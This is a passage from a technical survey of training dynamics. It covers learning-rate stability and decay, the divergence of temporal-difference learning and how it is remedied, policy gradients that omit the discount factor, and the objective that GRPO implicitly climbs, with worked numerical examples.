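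However, a near-zero expected change is not strong evidence of instability. Chen and colleagues prove that s cannot stay below 2ρ/η by a fixed margin forever if the gradients do not shrink too fast, because the loss would then fall without limit. A run of 40,000 steps that lowers the loss by a few units has a tiny average decrease per step, so the downhill and uphill terms must nearly cancel if either is much larger than that decrease. As with the noisy quadratic, this near-cancellation can happen at a learning rate well below the stability limit.

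They also found that this balance does not require the weights to bounce back and forth. For gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, the loss stops changing at exactly the learning rate where each step reverses the last. But in the 130-million-parameter runs, the median cosine between successive Muon directions was only −0.03 to −0.05. With momentum of 0.95, the median cosine between successive updates was +0.71, and s was still generally close to 2ρ/η. The training loss can therefore stall from one step to the next even when successive updates point in similar directions.

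Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through training. This put s 88 per cent above the balance point, and the loss initially rose. After 1,000 steps at the new rate, s had returned to within 1 per cent of balance. Once the learning rate had decayed at the end of the run, the copy with the doubled rate had the lower validation loss. They found the same ordering in a 22-million-parameter model, so the rise in the recorded loss was a poor guide to whether the change had helped.

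### Why the loss drops when the learning rate decays

In many pretraining runs, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and then drops sharply when the rate decays. Wen and co-authors explain this by picturing the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river at the bottom that slopes gently downhill. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also keeps them bouncing between the sides, well above it. Lowering the rate lets them sink towards the river, so the loss drops and reveals the progress that the bouncing had hidden.

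A simple loss shows the sizes involved:

L = x²/2 − 0.01y

Here y runs along the river and x runs across the valley, where the loss is the earlier noisy quadratic with noise variance 1. At η = 0.1, movement along the river lowers the loss by 0.00001 per step, while the noise again adds 0.026 on average. Cutting η to 0.01 reduces the noise's contribution to 0.0025 within a few hundred steps. Lowering the loss by the same 0.024 through movement along the river would take almost 2,400 steps at η = 0.1. However, using η = 0.01 from the start would have made progress along the river ten times slower.

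The excess could come from noise, as here, or from instability. The decay experiments of Cai and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate reduces both, since the runs moved away from the edge and smaller steps also average out more noise. The result on doubling Muon's learning rate also fits this picture, because the weights climb the valley sides at first but travel further along the river before the decay.

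Wen and co-authors showed that such a landscape can arise even when a model learns only which token tends to follow which. Some tokens have more predictable successors than others, which affects the curvature. When there are two possible next tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.01 when p = 0.99, so uncertain predictions tend to form the steep sides.

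They also tested a practical consequence in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. To get a usable model partway through a run, people often decay the learning rate on a copy, then continue training from the weights before the decay. If the decay mainly moves the weights down to the river, training should be able to continue from the decayed weights instead. Across a range of compute budgets, this variant produced better models than the schedules they compared it with.

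That supports the river-valley account only indirectly, because a schedule can work well for other reasons. The account is also simplified, because some directions have negative curvature, so the valley cannot curve upward in every direction across the river. Adam's rescaling also changes which directions count as steep.

### What remains unmeasured at frontier scale

The direct measurements above stop at 787 million parameters for AdamW and about a billion for Muon. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kalra and co-authors that reports edge-like behaviour with AdamW at up to 7 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and these results do not show whether they train below, at or beyond the edge. Compute is one obstacle to measuring this, because the method of Cai and colleagues needs hundreds of Hessian-vector products at every checkpoint, each taking about three times as much compute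 as a gradient.

When a token is rare, v is tiny for its weights, so Adam greatly magnifies their curvature. Cai and colleagues found that this distorted their measurements, so they used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257 and removed sequences with rare tokens from the test data. Their results therefore describe the curvature from common tokens. In a model with a full vocabulary, the directions that belong to rare tokens could be much less stable.

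Those weights are also where Adam's average update seems most likely to point the wrong way, because their gradients are usually small and occasionally large. One could check this without the Hessian by freezing a checkpoint, computing Adam's update on many separate batches, and comparing the average with an accurate estimate of the full gradient.

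## Temporal-difference learning: an update that is no function's gradient

Every update in the earlier sections started from the gradient of a loss, even if the optimiser then rescaled it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the main methods of reinforcement learning, leaves out part of the gradient. The resulting update is generally not the gradient of any function, even on average. TD learning converges in some important cases and diverges in some very simple ones, and whether the update is a gradient is a poor predictor of which will happen.

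### Learning an estimate from an estimate

In reinforcement learning, an agent (for example, a program that plays a board game) moves through a series of states and receives a numerical reward after each move. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward to about a third of its size.

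Suppose that the policy is fixed and we only want to learn the values. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s, computed from weights w. We could wait until all the rewards have arrived and fit V to the totals, which is ordinary regression. TD learning doesn't wait. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it takes r + γV(s′) as a target for V(s):

w ← w + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))∇V(s)

Here α is the learning rate, the usual notation in reinforcement learning. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives the example of someone who predicts every day where a stock index will end the year. If the prediction drops one day, TD learning lowers the earlier predictions without waiting for the year to end.

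The update would be a gradient step on half the squared difference between the target and V(s) if the target were fixed. But the target also depends on w, and TD learning omits the gradient term for how the target changes, so people call it a semi-gradient method. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each step as a stochastic gradient step on a loss whose target is frozen at the current weights. The next step uses a different loss, because the weights have changed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, conclude for this reason that TD learning is "not a true steepest descent method".

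### Two states and one weight

An example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows what can go wrong. The agent moves from a state with estimated value w to one with estimated value 2w and receives no reward. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose we update only the first state.

The target is 1.8w, so the error is 0.8w and the step raises w to 1.08w. Measured against the frozen target, the squared error falls by 19 per cent. But the new weight moves the target to 1.944w, and against that target the squared error is 17 per cent higher than before the step. Every step multiplies w by

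1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.08

and after 100 steps w is about 2,200 times its starting size. If all rewards are zero, the correct value of w is zero. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. Including the omitted term would turn the step into true gradient descent on (0.8w)²/2, and w would shrink by 6.4 per cent a step.

With a single weight, any smooth update is the gradient of some function, so this divergence does not come from the lack of a potential function. The update here goes downhill on −0.4w², which has no minimum and does not measure how accurate the estimates are.

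Here w grows because we never update the second state. Suppose instead that the agent always returns from the second state to the first, again without reward, and that we update both. In the second state the target is 0.9w and the estimate is 2w, so the step multiplies w by 0.78. Each round trip therefore multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.78, or about 0.84, so w shrinks toward zero. On average, w grows only if more than 73 per cent of the updates are in the first state.

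### Three states in a cycle

With more weights, the average update can fail to be a gradient. Suppose that the estimates are linear, V(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the state. The average update is then α(b − Aw), with

b = E[rφ(s)] and A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ]

By the symmetry test, a potential exists only if A is symmetric. The φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ term in A is always symmetric, but the φ(s)φ(s′)ᵀ term generally is not, because s comes before s′.

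Take three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, with γ = 0.9 and a separate weight for the value of each state. Then

A = (1/3) × rows (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 1, −0.9), (−0.9, 0, 1)

which is not symmetric. Its eigenvalues are 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i. The imaginary parts make the estimates rotate around the solution, and the positive real parts pull them towards it, so they spiral inwards. The rotation would be hard to see, because the spiralling part of the error shrinks by a factor of about 120,000 in a single turn. The eigenvalue of 0.033 belongs to an error shared equally by all three estimates, which dies away much more slowly and without rotating.

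If the agent picks its direction round the cycle at random on each move, A becomes symmetric. Its eigenvalues are 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483, the same as before but without the imaginary parts. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that, with linear estimates, the average TD update is exactly a gradient whenever the agent makes every transition as often as its reverse, which is the detailed balance condition from the section on limit cycles. Otherwise the symmetric part of A still gives the gradient of a quadratic with its minimum at the TD solution, and the antisymmetric part adds rotation.

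### When TD learning converges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the inward pull wins in general, under these conditions:

- The policy is fixed, and the next state depends only on the current one.
- The updates follow the agent's actual path, and in the long run the agent visits every state a positive fraction of the time.
- The estimates are linear, and no feature is a combination of the others.
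- The learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

With a finite number of states, the weights then converge with probability one to the unique point w* where Aw* = b. (The theorem also assumes that the states do not recur in a fixed rhythm, which would exclude the three-state cycle. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the proof does not need this assumption.)

The core of the proof is the inequality

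(w − w*) · (b − Aw) ≤ −(1 − γ)‖V − V*‖²

where V* is the estimate at w*, and the squared norm on the right weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The inequality holds because replacing each state's estimate with the average estimate of its successors can't increase this norm, and the discount factor then shrinks it. So the average update always has a component towards w*, and the squared distance to w* is a Lyapunov function, though nobody can compute it without knowing w*.

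The weights do not necessarily settle where the estimates are most accurate. If the features cannot represent the true values exactly, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound is that the error at w* is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error, or ten times at γ = 0.9. In a footnote, they credit V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound, which is 2.3 times at the same γ. A variant called TD(1) uses the rewards that follow instead of the next estimate. It is on average steepest descent on the true prediction error, and it reaches the smallest error. People often still prefer to use estimates because experiments suggest that they make learning faster.

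### Baird's counterexample

Often the data come from a different policy than the one whose values we want to learn. An agent might explore at random while learning the value of playing well, or learn from records of someone else's behaviour. This is called off-policy learning, and it violates the theorem's condition on how often each state is updated.

In 1995 Leemon Baird gave an example in which off-policy TD learning diverges even though the features can represent the true values exactly. The standard version has seven states and eight weights. For i from 1 to 6, the estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and for state 7 it is w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are zero, so setting every weight to zero gives the true values. The policy being evaluated always moves to state 7, but the data cover all seven states equally.

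Suppose γ is 0.99 and every weight starts at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. The first six estimates are 3, and the seventh is 12. Each of the first six states has a target of 11.88, and its update raises w₈ by 8.88α. The update in state 7 lowers w₈ by only 0.24α. Since the estimate for state 7 contains 2w₈, the targets rise too, as in the two-state example. The weights go to infinity at any positive learning rate, even if we replace the noisy updates with their exact average.

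Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that such failures extend beyond one example. For any fixed way of sampling states independently of the agent's path, they could construct a problem with linear estimates on which TD learning diverges, provided γ is close enough to 1.

### Restoring an objective

Baird proposed descending the squared error directly, including the term that TD learning omits. When moves are random, this means minimising the square of the Bellman error, which is the average TD error in each state. The gradient of this square contains a product of two averages over the next state, so an unbiased estimate requires two independent next states from the same starting state. A simulator can provide these, but ordinary experience usually doesn't. Sutton and colleagues add that the method often learns slowly in practice.

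Gradient-TD methods use a different objective, the projected Bellman error, which counts only the part of the error that the features can represent:

J(w) = (b − Aw) · C⁻¹(b − Aw), with C = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]

J is zero exactly where the average TD update, b − Aw, is zero. Gradient descent on J multiplies that update by AᵀC⁻¹. In the two-state example, A is −0.8 and C is 1, so this changes the step from +0.8αw to −0.64αw, and w shrinks.

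Inverting C would take a lot of computation with many features, so these methods learn C⁻¹(b − Aw) in a second set of weights by regressing the TD errors on the features. Computation per step still grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But the second set has its own learning rate, which Sutton and colleagues say people have to tune for each problem to get good performance. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, credits gradient-TD methods with solving the divergence on Baird's example.

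Sutton and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, emphatic TD, which needs only one set of weights and one learning rate. It weights each update according to how often the agent would reach a state if it started from the states in the data and then followed the policy being evaluated. They prove that this makes A positive definite, meaning that w · Aw > 0 for every nonzero w, so the average update is stable even off-policy. A can still be asymmetric, however, so the average update is not in general the gradient of any function.

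### Neural networks

The convergence theorem also requires the estimates to be linear in the weights, and a neural network's estimates are not. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear example in which TD learning diverges even though the updates follow the agent's path.

The three-state cycle shows how this can happen. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the correct estimates are zero, and a single weight θ moves the three estimates along a spiral around zero, in the plane where they add up to zero. Their distance from zero grows by about 10 per cent per radian. The average TD update pulls the estimates inwards with strength 0.48 and sideways with strength 0.26, relative to their distance from zero. The sideways pull was harmless when each state had its own weight, but now the estimates can move only along the spiral, which runs almost entirely sideways. Only a tenth of the inward pull,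 0.048, acts along it. If the sideways pull points in the spiral's outward direction, it outweighs this, and the estimates grow without limit, by a factor of about 1.9 per turn.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can diverge in this way. An ordinary network has many weights and can usually change its estimates in many directions, so a single narrow spiral is an extreme case.

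### Target networks

Deep Q-learning combines neural networks with off-policy learning. The network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The target for a transition is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The deep Q-network (DQN; Mnih et al., 2015) draws its training batches from a store of transitions that earlier versions of the policy produced.

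DQN also keeps a second copy of the network, called the target network, with weights w⁻. It trains the main network on

L(w) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w))²]

and copies w into w⁻ at regular intervals. Between copies, w⁻ is constant and the update really is the gradient of a loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "a temporarily stable objective". (The objective still changes a little as new transitions enter the store.) *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) analyses the method as two nested loops. The inner loop runs SGD on a fixed target, and the outer loop replaces the target. DQN therefore descends a sequence of losses, each for a while, but no single loss has to fall over the whole run.

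Freezing the target does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state example, the loss after each copy is smallest at w = 1.8w⁻, so even minimising it perfectly makes w larger. The table shows how much w grows in 100 steps at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Steps between copies | Growth of w in 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,200-fold |
| 10 | 66-fold |
| 100 | 1.8-fold |

Every step in every row lowers the current loss. Copying less often slows the divergence a great deal but does not prevent it. It would also slow learning on a problem where the estimates converge.

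Many later algorithms instead move the target weights a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at every step. The loss then changes continually but slowly.

### Are target networks needed?

The usual argument for target networks, given in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that if one network produces both predictions and targets, each update changes both, which can lead to divergence. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) says that target networks have strong empirical support, but that the usual theory of linear Q-learning does not fully explain their stabilising effect.

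*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes two methods that do without a separate target network. DeepMellow changes how the target is computed from the next state's Q-values and learns faster without a target network. FR-DQN computes its targets with the current network but still relies on an old copy of the weights for stability, adding a penalty for moving too far from that copy's Q-values.

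The counterexamples prove that divergence is possible, but not how often it happens in deep TD learning, and a brief search found no measurement of this from 2025 or 2026. One could measure it by training the same networks with and without a target network and checking the size of their value estimates. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so estimates that keep growing far beyond 100 must be diverging. The training loss would be a less reliable sign, because it measures the distance to a target that moves with the estimates.

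## Policy gradients with the discount factor left out

TD learning estimates how good a policy is, whereas policy gradient methods change the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected return. The exact formula for that direction includes a discount factor that many implementations leave out, and the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Whether it still raises the expected return depends largely on whether different states share weights.

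### The policy gradient theorem

Let θ be the weights of a policy, and let π(a|s) be the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The agent acts in episodes that eventually end. Two objectives are in common use, the undiscounted return and the discounted return:

J(θ) = E[Σₜ Rₜ] and J_γ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗRₜ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The loss is minus the return, so descending the loss means raising the return.

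Nobody can differentiate the environment, but nobody has to, because the weights affect the return only through the probabilities of the actions. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, one can estimate the gradient from actions that the agent actually took. The policy gradient theorem gives

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ) Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Here Q_γ(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the return that follows it. The discount factor γ appears both inside Q_γ, where it discounts later rewards relative to the time of the action, and in the outer factor γᵗ, which discounts the action itself relative to the start of the episode. For the undiscounted return, γ and γᵗ are both 1.

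Most people care about the undiscounted return but still discount inside Q, because distant rewards make the estimates noisy. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a guide to the basic algorithm, notes this mismatch between the stated objective and typical implementations. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) tested five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 on simulated robots. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance, even though performance was measured by the undiscounted return.

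### Surrogate losses and PPO

Software for training networks expects a loss, so programmers write one whose gradient is the desired update:

−(average over the batch of ln π(a|s) × weight)

The weight is the return that followed the action, or an estimate of it. The gradient of this surrogate loss is correct at the current parameters, using data the current policy has just produced. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, warns that the loss's value does not measure performance, and that minimising the loss on one batch usually makes the policy much worse.

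The first problem arises even with a single decision. Suppose one action has reward 1, the other has reward 0, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p. The expected return is p, and the expected surrogate loss on fresh data is −p ln p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the policy improves but the loss rises from 0.23 to 0.37. By p = 0.9, the loss has fallen to 0.09.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and co-authors introduced in 2017, takes several steps on each batch before collecting a new one, so it needs some protection against the second problem. Let ρ be the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the agent took it. Let A be the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state. PPO maximises the average of

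min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. Take ε = 0.2 and an action with probability 0.3 and advantage 2. Its term rises from 2 to 2.4 as the probability rises to 0.36, and then stays flat, so this action provides no gradient for going further. At the start of each batch every ρ is 1 and the gradient is the usual one. The value at that point is just the average advantage, which is zero in expectation for good and bad policies alike.

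Clipping is a practical substitute for a guarantee that holds only for tiny policy changes. Zhang and colleagues restate an earlier lemma that the discounted return rises by at least the gain in the unclipped surrogate minus a penalty. The penalty is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage times the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.001 and a largest advantage of 1 give a penalty of about 40.

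That lemma gives less weight to states the agent reaches later. In practice, PPO usually weights every step in the batch equally, which leaves out the outer γᵗ.

### Dropping the outer factor

At γ = 0.99, the exact update gives an action at step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first action. Dropping γᵗ gives them equal weight:

F(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ) Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several popular algorithms of this kind give biased estimates of the discounted gradient, although their inventors had claimed the estimates were unbiased. That left open whether F was the gradient of some other function. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proved that, in general, F is not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas issued a corrected version in October 2026, which keeps the main result and narrows some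 of the claims around it.

Their proof starts by rewriting F as a sum over states,

F = Σₛ d(s) ∇V_γ(s)

where V_γ(s) is the discounted value of state s, and d(s) is the probability of starting there plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that the undiscounted return is Σₛ d(s)V_γ(s), with the same d. By the product rule,

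∇J = F + Σₛ V_γ(s) ∇d(s)

So F leaves out how the weights affect which states the agent visits, much as TD learning leaves out how the weights affect its target. The omitted term is proportional to 1 − γ, so it is zero at γ = 1, a common setting for training language models.

### No potential, but the return still rises

Nota and Thomas prove their theorem with an example in which the agent makes at most two decisions. The agent starts in state 1, where action 1 leads to state 2 and action 2 ends the episode. In state 2, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 0, and the episode ends either way. The policy chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ₁) in state 1 and σ(θ₂) in state 2, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

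In state 1, action 1 is worth γσ(θ₂) and action 2 is worth nothing. Raising θ₁ shifts probability to action 1 at the rate σ′(θ₁), so the first component of F is γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂). The agent reaches state 2 with probability σ(θ₁), and there action 1 is worth 1 more than action 2. Hence

F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂))

With the outer factor, the second component would also contain γ, and F would be the gradient of the discounted return, γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). Without it, the cross-derivatives are

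∂F₂/∂θ₁ = σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

The two cross-derivatives of F differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive everywhere if γ < 1. F therefore fails the symmetry test everywhere and is not the gradient of any function, even in a small region. The failure is mild when γ is near 1. If F were a gradient, its integral around a closed loop in weight space would be zero. Here the integral can be at most 1 − γ in size, for a return between 0 and 1.

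A further check, which is not in the paper, shows that the update nevertheless works. The undiscounted return is J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and F is its true gradient with the first component multiplied by γ. Along the path dθ/dt = F,

dJ/dt = γ(∂J/∂θ₁)² + (∂J/∂θ₂)² > 0

Here F has the form P∇L from the first section, with P = diag(γ, 1). The return is a Lyapunov function, although F is not the gradient of any function. Rescaling θ₁ would turn F into an ordinary gradient. When γ > 0, both components of F are always positive, so exact steps of any size raise the return. With a constant step size, the policy approaches the best one.

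The argument extends to any policy with separate parameters for each state. The exact gradient weights each state by its discounted number of visits, and F weights it by its undiscounted number. If γ > 0, both numbers are positive for every state the agent reaches, so dropping γᵗ only multiplies each state's part of the gradient by a positive number. Small enough exact steps along F therefore still increase the discounted return.

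*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that policies that give each state its own weights converge to the optimal return with exact uncorrected updates at any constant step size. The theorem covers two standard forms of such policies and assumes, among other things, that the agent can start in every state.

### An update that finds the worst policy

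Nota and Thomas's other example uses a single weight θ for all states, so the policy chooses action 1 with probability p = σ(θ) in every state. The rewards are as follows.

| Decision | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 1 | −1 |
| State 2, at once | −2 | 2 |
| State 2, one step later | 100 | −100 |

The agent passes through both states in every episode. Always choosing action 1 is better than always choosing action 2, with or without discounting. The undiscounted returns are 99 and −99. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the discounted returns are 1 and −1.

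At γ = 0, Q contains only the immediate reward. State 1 contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and state 2 contributes −4p(1 − p), which gives

F = −2p(1 − p)

This is negative at every θ. Exact updates push p towards zero, and the returns approach −1 and −99, the worst any policy can achieve. The outer factor would have prevented this, because it is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 and would have left only the positive term.

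The cause is that the two states share a weight. When each state has its own weights, changing the relative importance of the states only affects how fast each state's weights move. Here the two states push the same weight in opposite directions, and dropping γᵗ changes which push is stronger. The lack of a potential is not the cause, because with a single weight F is the gradient of −2p.

A discount factor of zero is unrealistic, but Nota and Thomas say that similar failures can occur at 0.99 or higher if episodes are long. For example, suppose 500 steps separate the successive rewards in the table and γ = 0.99. The reward of 100 is then worth 0.66 from state 2, too little to offset the −2, and F is −0.69p(1 − p). The policy again goes to action 2. Its discounted return approaches −0.99 and its undiscounted return −99, the lowest values a policy with this single weight can reach. At γ =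 0.991 the same reward is worth 1.09, and the update moves the policy in the right direction. Whether a given γ is high enough therefore depends on how long the important rewards take to arrive.

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) gives a case in which the contributions cancel exactly. The agent alternates forever between two states that share one weight. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action gives the reverse. The agent always starts in the first state, so the discounted return is higher for the action that gives 1 there, but F is zero for every policy. In the paper's experiment at γ = 0.9, the uncorrected algorithm did not learn the better action, while two corrected versions did.

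Zero is the correct gradient for average reward, since every policy in this example earns an average of zero per step. That fits Thomas's argument that uncorrected algorithms suit average reward better than discounted return. Nota and Thomas caution that Thomas's result needs an extra condition and does not give F an objective in episodic tasks.

### What the review of eight papers found

Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library (A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO). All eight algorithms left out explicit outer discounting, and only one of the papers pointed this out.

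The A3C and ACKTR papers made false statements about the gradient. The A3C paper, for instance, described an update without the outer discount factor as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper claimed that such methods optimise average reward, but it cited Thomas, who had shown something weaker. Nota and Thomas judged three other papers misleading but not strictly false.

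As the revised version explains, their theorem covers the expected update summed over whole episodes, with exact Q-values and data from the current policy, so it does not show that these eight algorithms lack an objective. ACKTR also rescales the gradient, and SAC uses stored data from older policies and adds a term that rewards randomness. PPO follows the gradient of a fixed surrogate while it reuses a batch, as DQN does between updates to its target network, whereas the theorem concerns how the update behaves as the policy and its data change from batch to batch. Even for the plain update, F can be a gradient in some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes.

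### How close is the update to a true gradient?

Nota's formula suggests a remedy, which is to raise γ towards 1 during training without otherwise changing the update. If the learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions and 1 − γ shrinks at least in proportion to the rates, exact updates drive the gradient of the undiscounted return to zero. The proof bounds the error by (1 − γ) times a constant that grows with the number of states and the size of the returns, so it does not show that γ = 0.99 is close enough to 1. It also assumes a limit on how quickly the policy can change with its weights, and Nota says standard neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption.

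Wang and colleagues keep γ fixed and find that the difference between the uncorrected direction and the exact gradient again shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. If this difference is shorter than the exact gradient, the uncorrected update must still point uphill on the discounted return. Near a stationary point, the exact gradient becomes too short to guarantee this. Their convergence result for general policies therefore shows only that the exact gradient becomes small at some points in training, not that it goes to zero.

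When each state has its own softmax weights, they can also say which update is faster. Let d_γ(s) be the discounted share of visits to state s under the best policy, and d(s) the undiscounted share. If every state has a single best action, the ratio of the uncorrected method's shortfall in return to the exact method's approaches

the average over states of d_γ(s)/d(s)

With discounted shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and undiscounted shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the average ratio of discounted to undiscounted share is 0.875, so the uncorrected update is slightly faster. If we swap the two sets of shares, the average is 2.33 and the uncorrected update is slower. Learning is slow in a rarely visited state, which holds up the whole policy, so a method is faster when it gives no state too small a share.

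In their neural-network experiments on three small tasks, the corrected and uncorrected runs generally became more alike as the discount factor γ rose. At lower values, the uncorrected version often learned faster, though on CliffWalking the corrected version sometimes improved faster at first.

### Does restoring the factor help?

The obvious correction is to put γᵗ back. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on twelve tasks, each pairing one of two simulated robots with a discount factor. Plain PPO did better than the corrected version on eight of the twelve, even when they scored both by the discounted return that the correction is supposed to optimise.

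The correction gives very little weight to much of the data. At γ = 0.95, the weights γᵗ over an episode of 1,000 steps add up to only 20. The network may still learn useful features from late steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a second output and training it on the late steps, which could then affect the acting policy only through the layers that the two outputs shared. In five of the eight tasks, this version roughly matched plain PPO by the end of training, which is decent evidence for their explanation. In three tasks, its advantage over the corrected version was unclear.

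They then reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, from the step at which γᵗ fell below 0.05 (step 59 at γ = 0.95). Training on the late steps now pushed the policy toward the wrong behaviour, and the corrected version beat plain PPO by a large margin on ten of the twelve tasks. This is the same conflict between early and late states as in the −99 example, but in a full algorithm with a neural network.

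Che and colleagues propose a correction that wastes less data. If the agent visits a state at steps 0 and 100 with γ = 0.99, the standard correction gives the visits weights of 1 and 0.37, while theirs gives both the average, 0.68. A small network learns to predict this average from the state. The two corrections have the same effect on average, but theirs is less noisy.

They compared it with plain PPO on six simulated tasks. The true mismatch is too hard to compute, so as a rough guide they measured how far the distribution of starting states was from the distribution of all states in the data.

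| Task | Distance | Averaged correction against plain PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.06 | About the same |
| Walker | 0.06 | About the same |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | About the same |
| Point Mass | 0.27 | Better |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | About the same |
| Mountain Car | 0.56 | Better |

On the four robot tasks (Ant, Walker, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), the standard γᵗ correction reduced the final return. The averaged correction helped only where the distance was large, and it did not help on Swimmer despite the large distance there. This is consistent with the examples with shared weights, where a mismatch does harm only if early and late states require different changes to the same weights. The distance measures how different the states are, not whether their updates conflict.

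## Reinforcement learning and online fine-tuning of language models

Reinforcement learning on language models usually sets the discount factor to 1, which avoids the problem in the previous section. In its simplest form, a popular algorithm for right-or-wrong rewards climbs a fixed function other than the average reward. This description no longer holds under several common features of real training runs. The objective also changes as the model learns if the rewards or the training data depend on the model.

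### The function that GRPO climbs

Take a fixed set of prompts, such as maths questions, and a checker that gives a response a reward R of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has the model write a group of G responses to each prompt. Response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

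and the update pushes its log-probability up or down in proportion. If two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which function this update climbs. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The average of R∇ln π is ∇p, by the same identity that gives the policy gradient theorem. Subtracting the mean reward does not change this, because the average of ∇ln π is zero. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

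∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The equality is just the chain rule, since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Over all the prompts, GRPO therefore climbs the sum of 2 arcsin √p. The derivation assumes large groups, fresh samples from the current model, no clipping and no adjustment for the length of a response. (It also leaves out the optimiser, usually AdamW, which adds its own distortions.)

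Davis and Recht apply the same analysis to other algorithms. They differ in how much they multiply ∇p for each prompt:

| Algorithm | Function it climbs | Multiplier at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Training only on the right responses | ln p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails, and just as much to those it almost always gets right.

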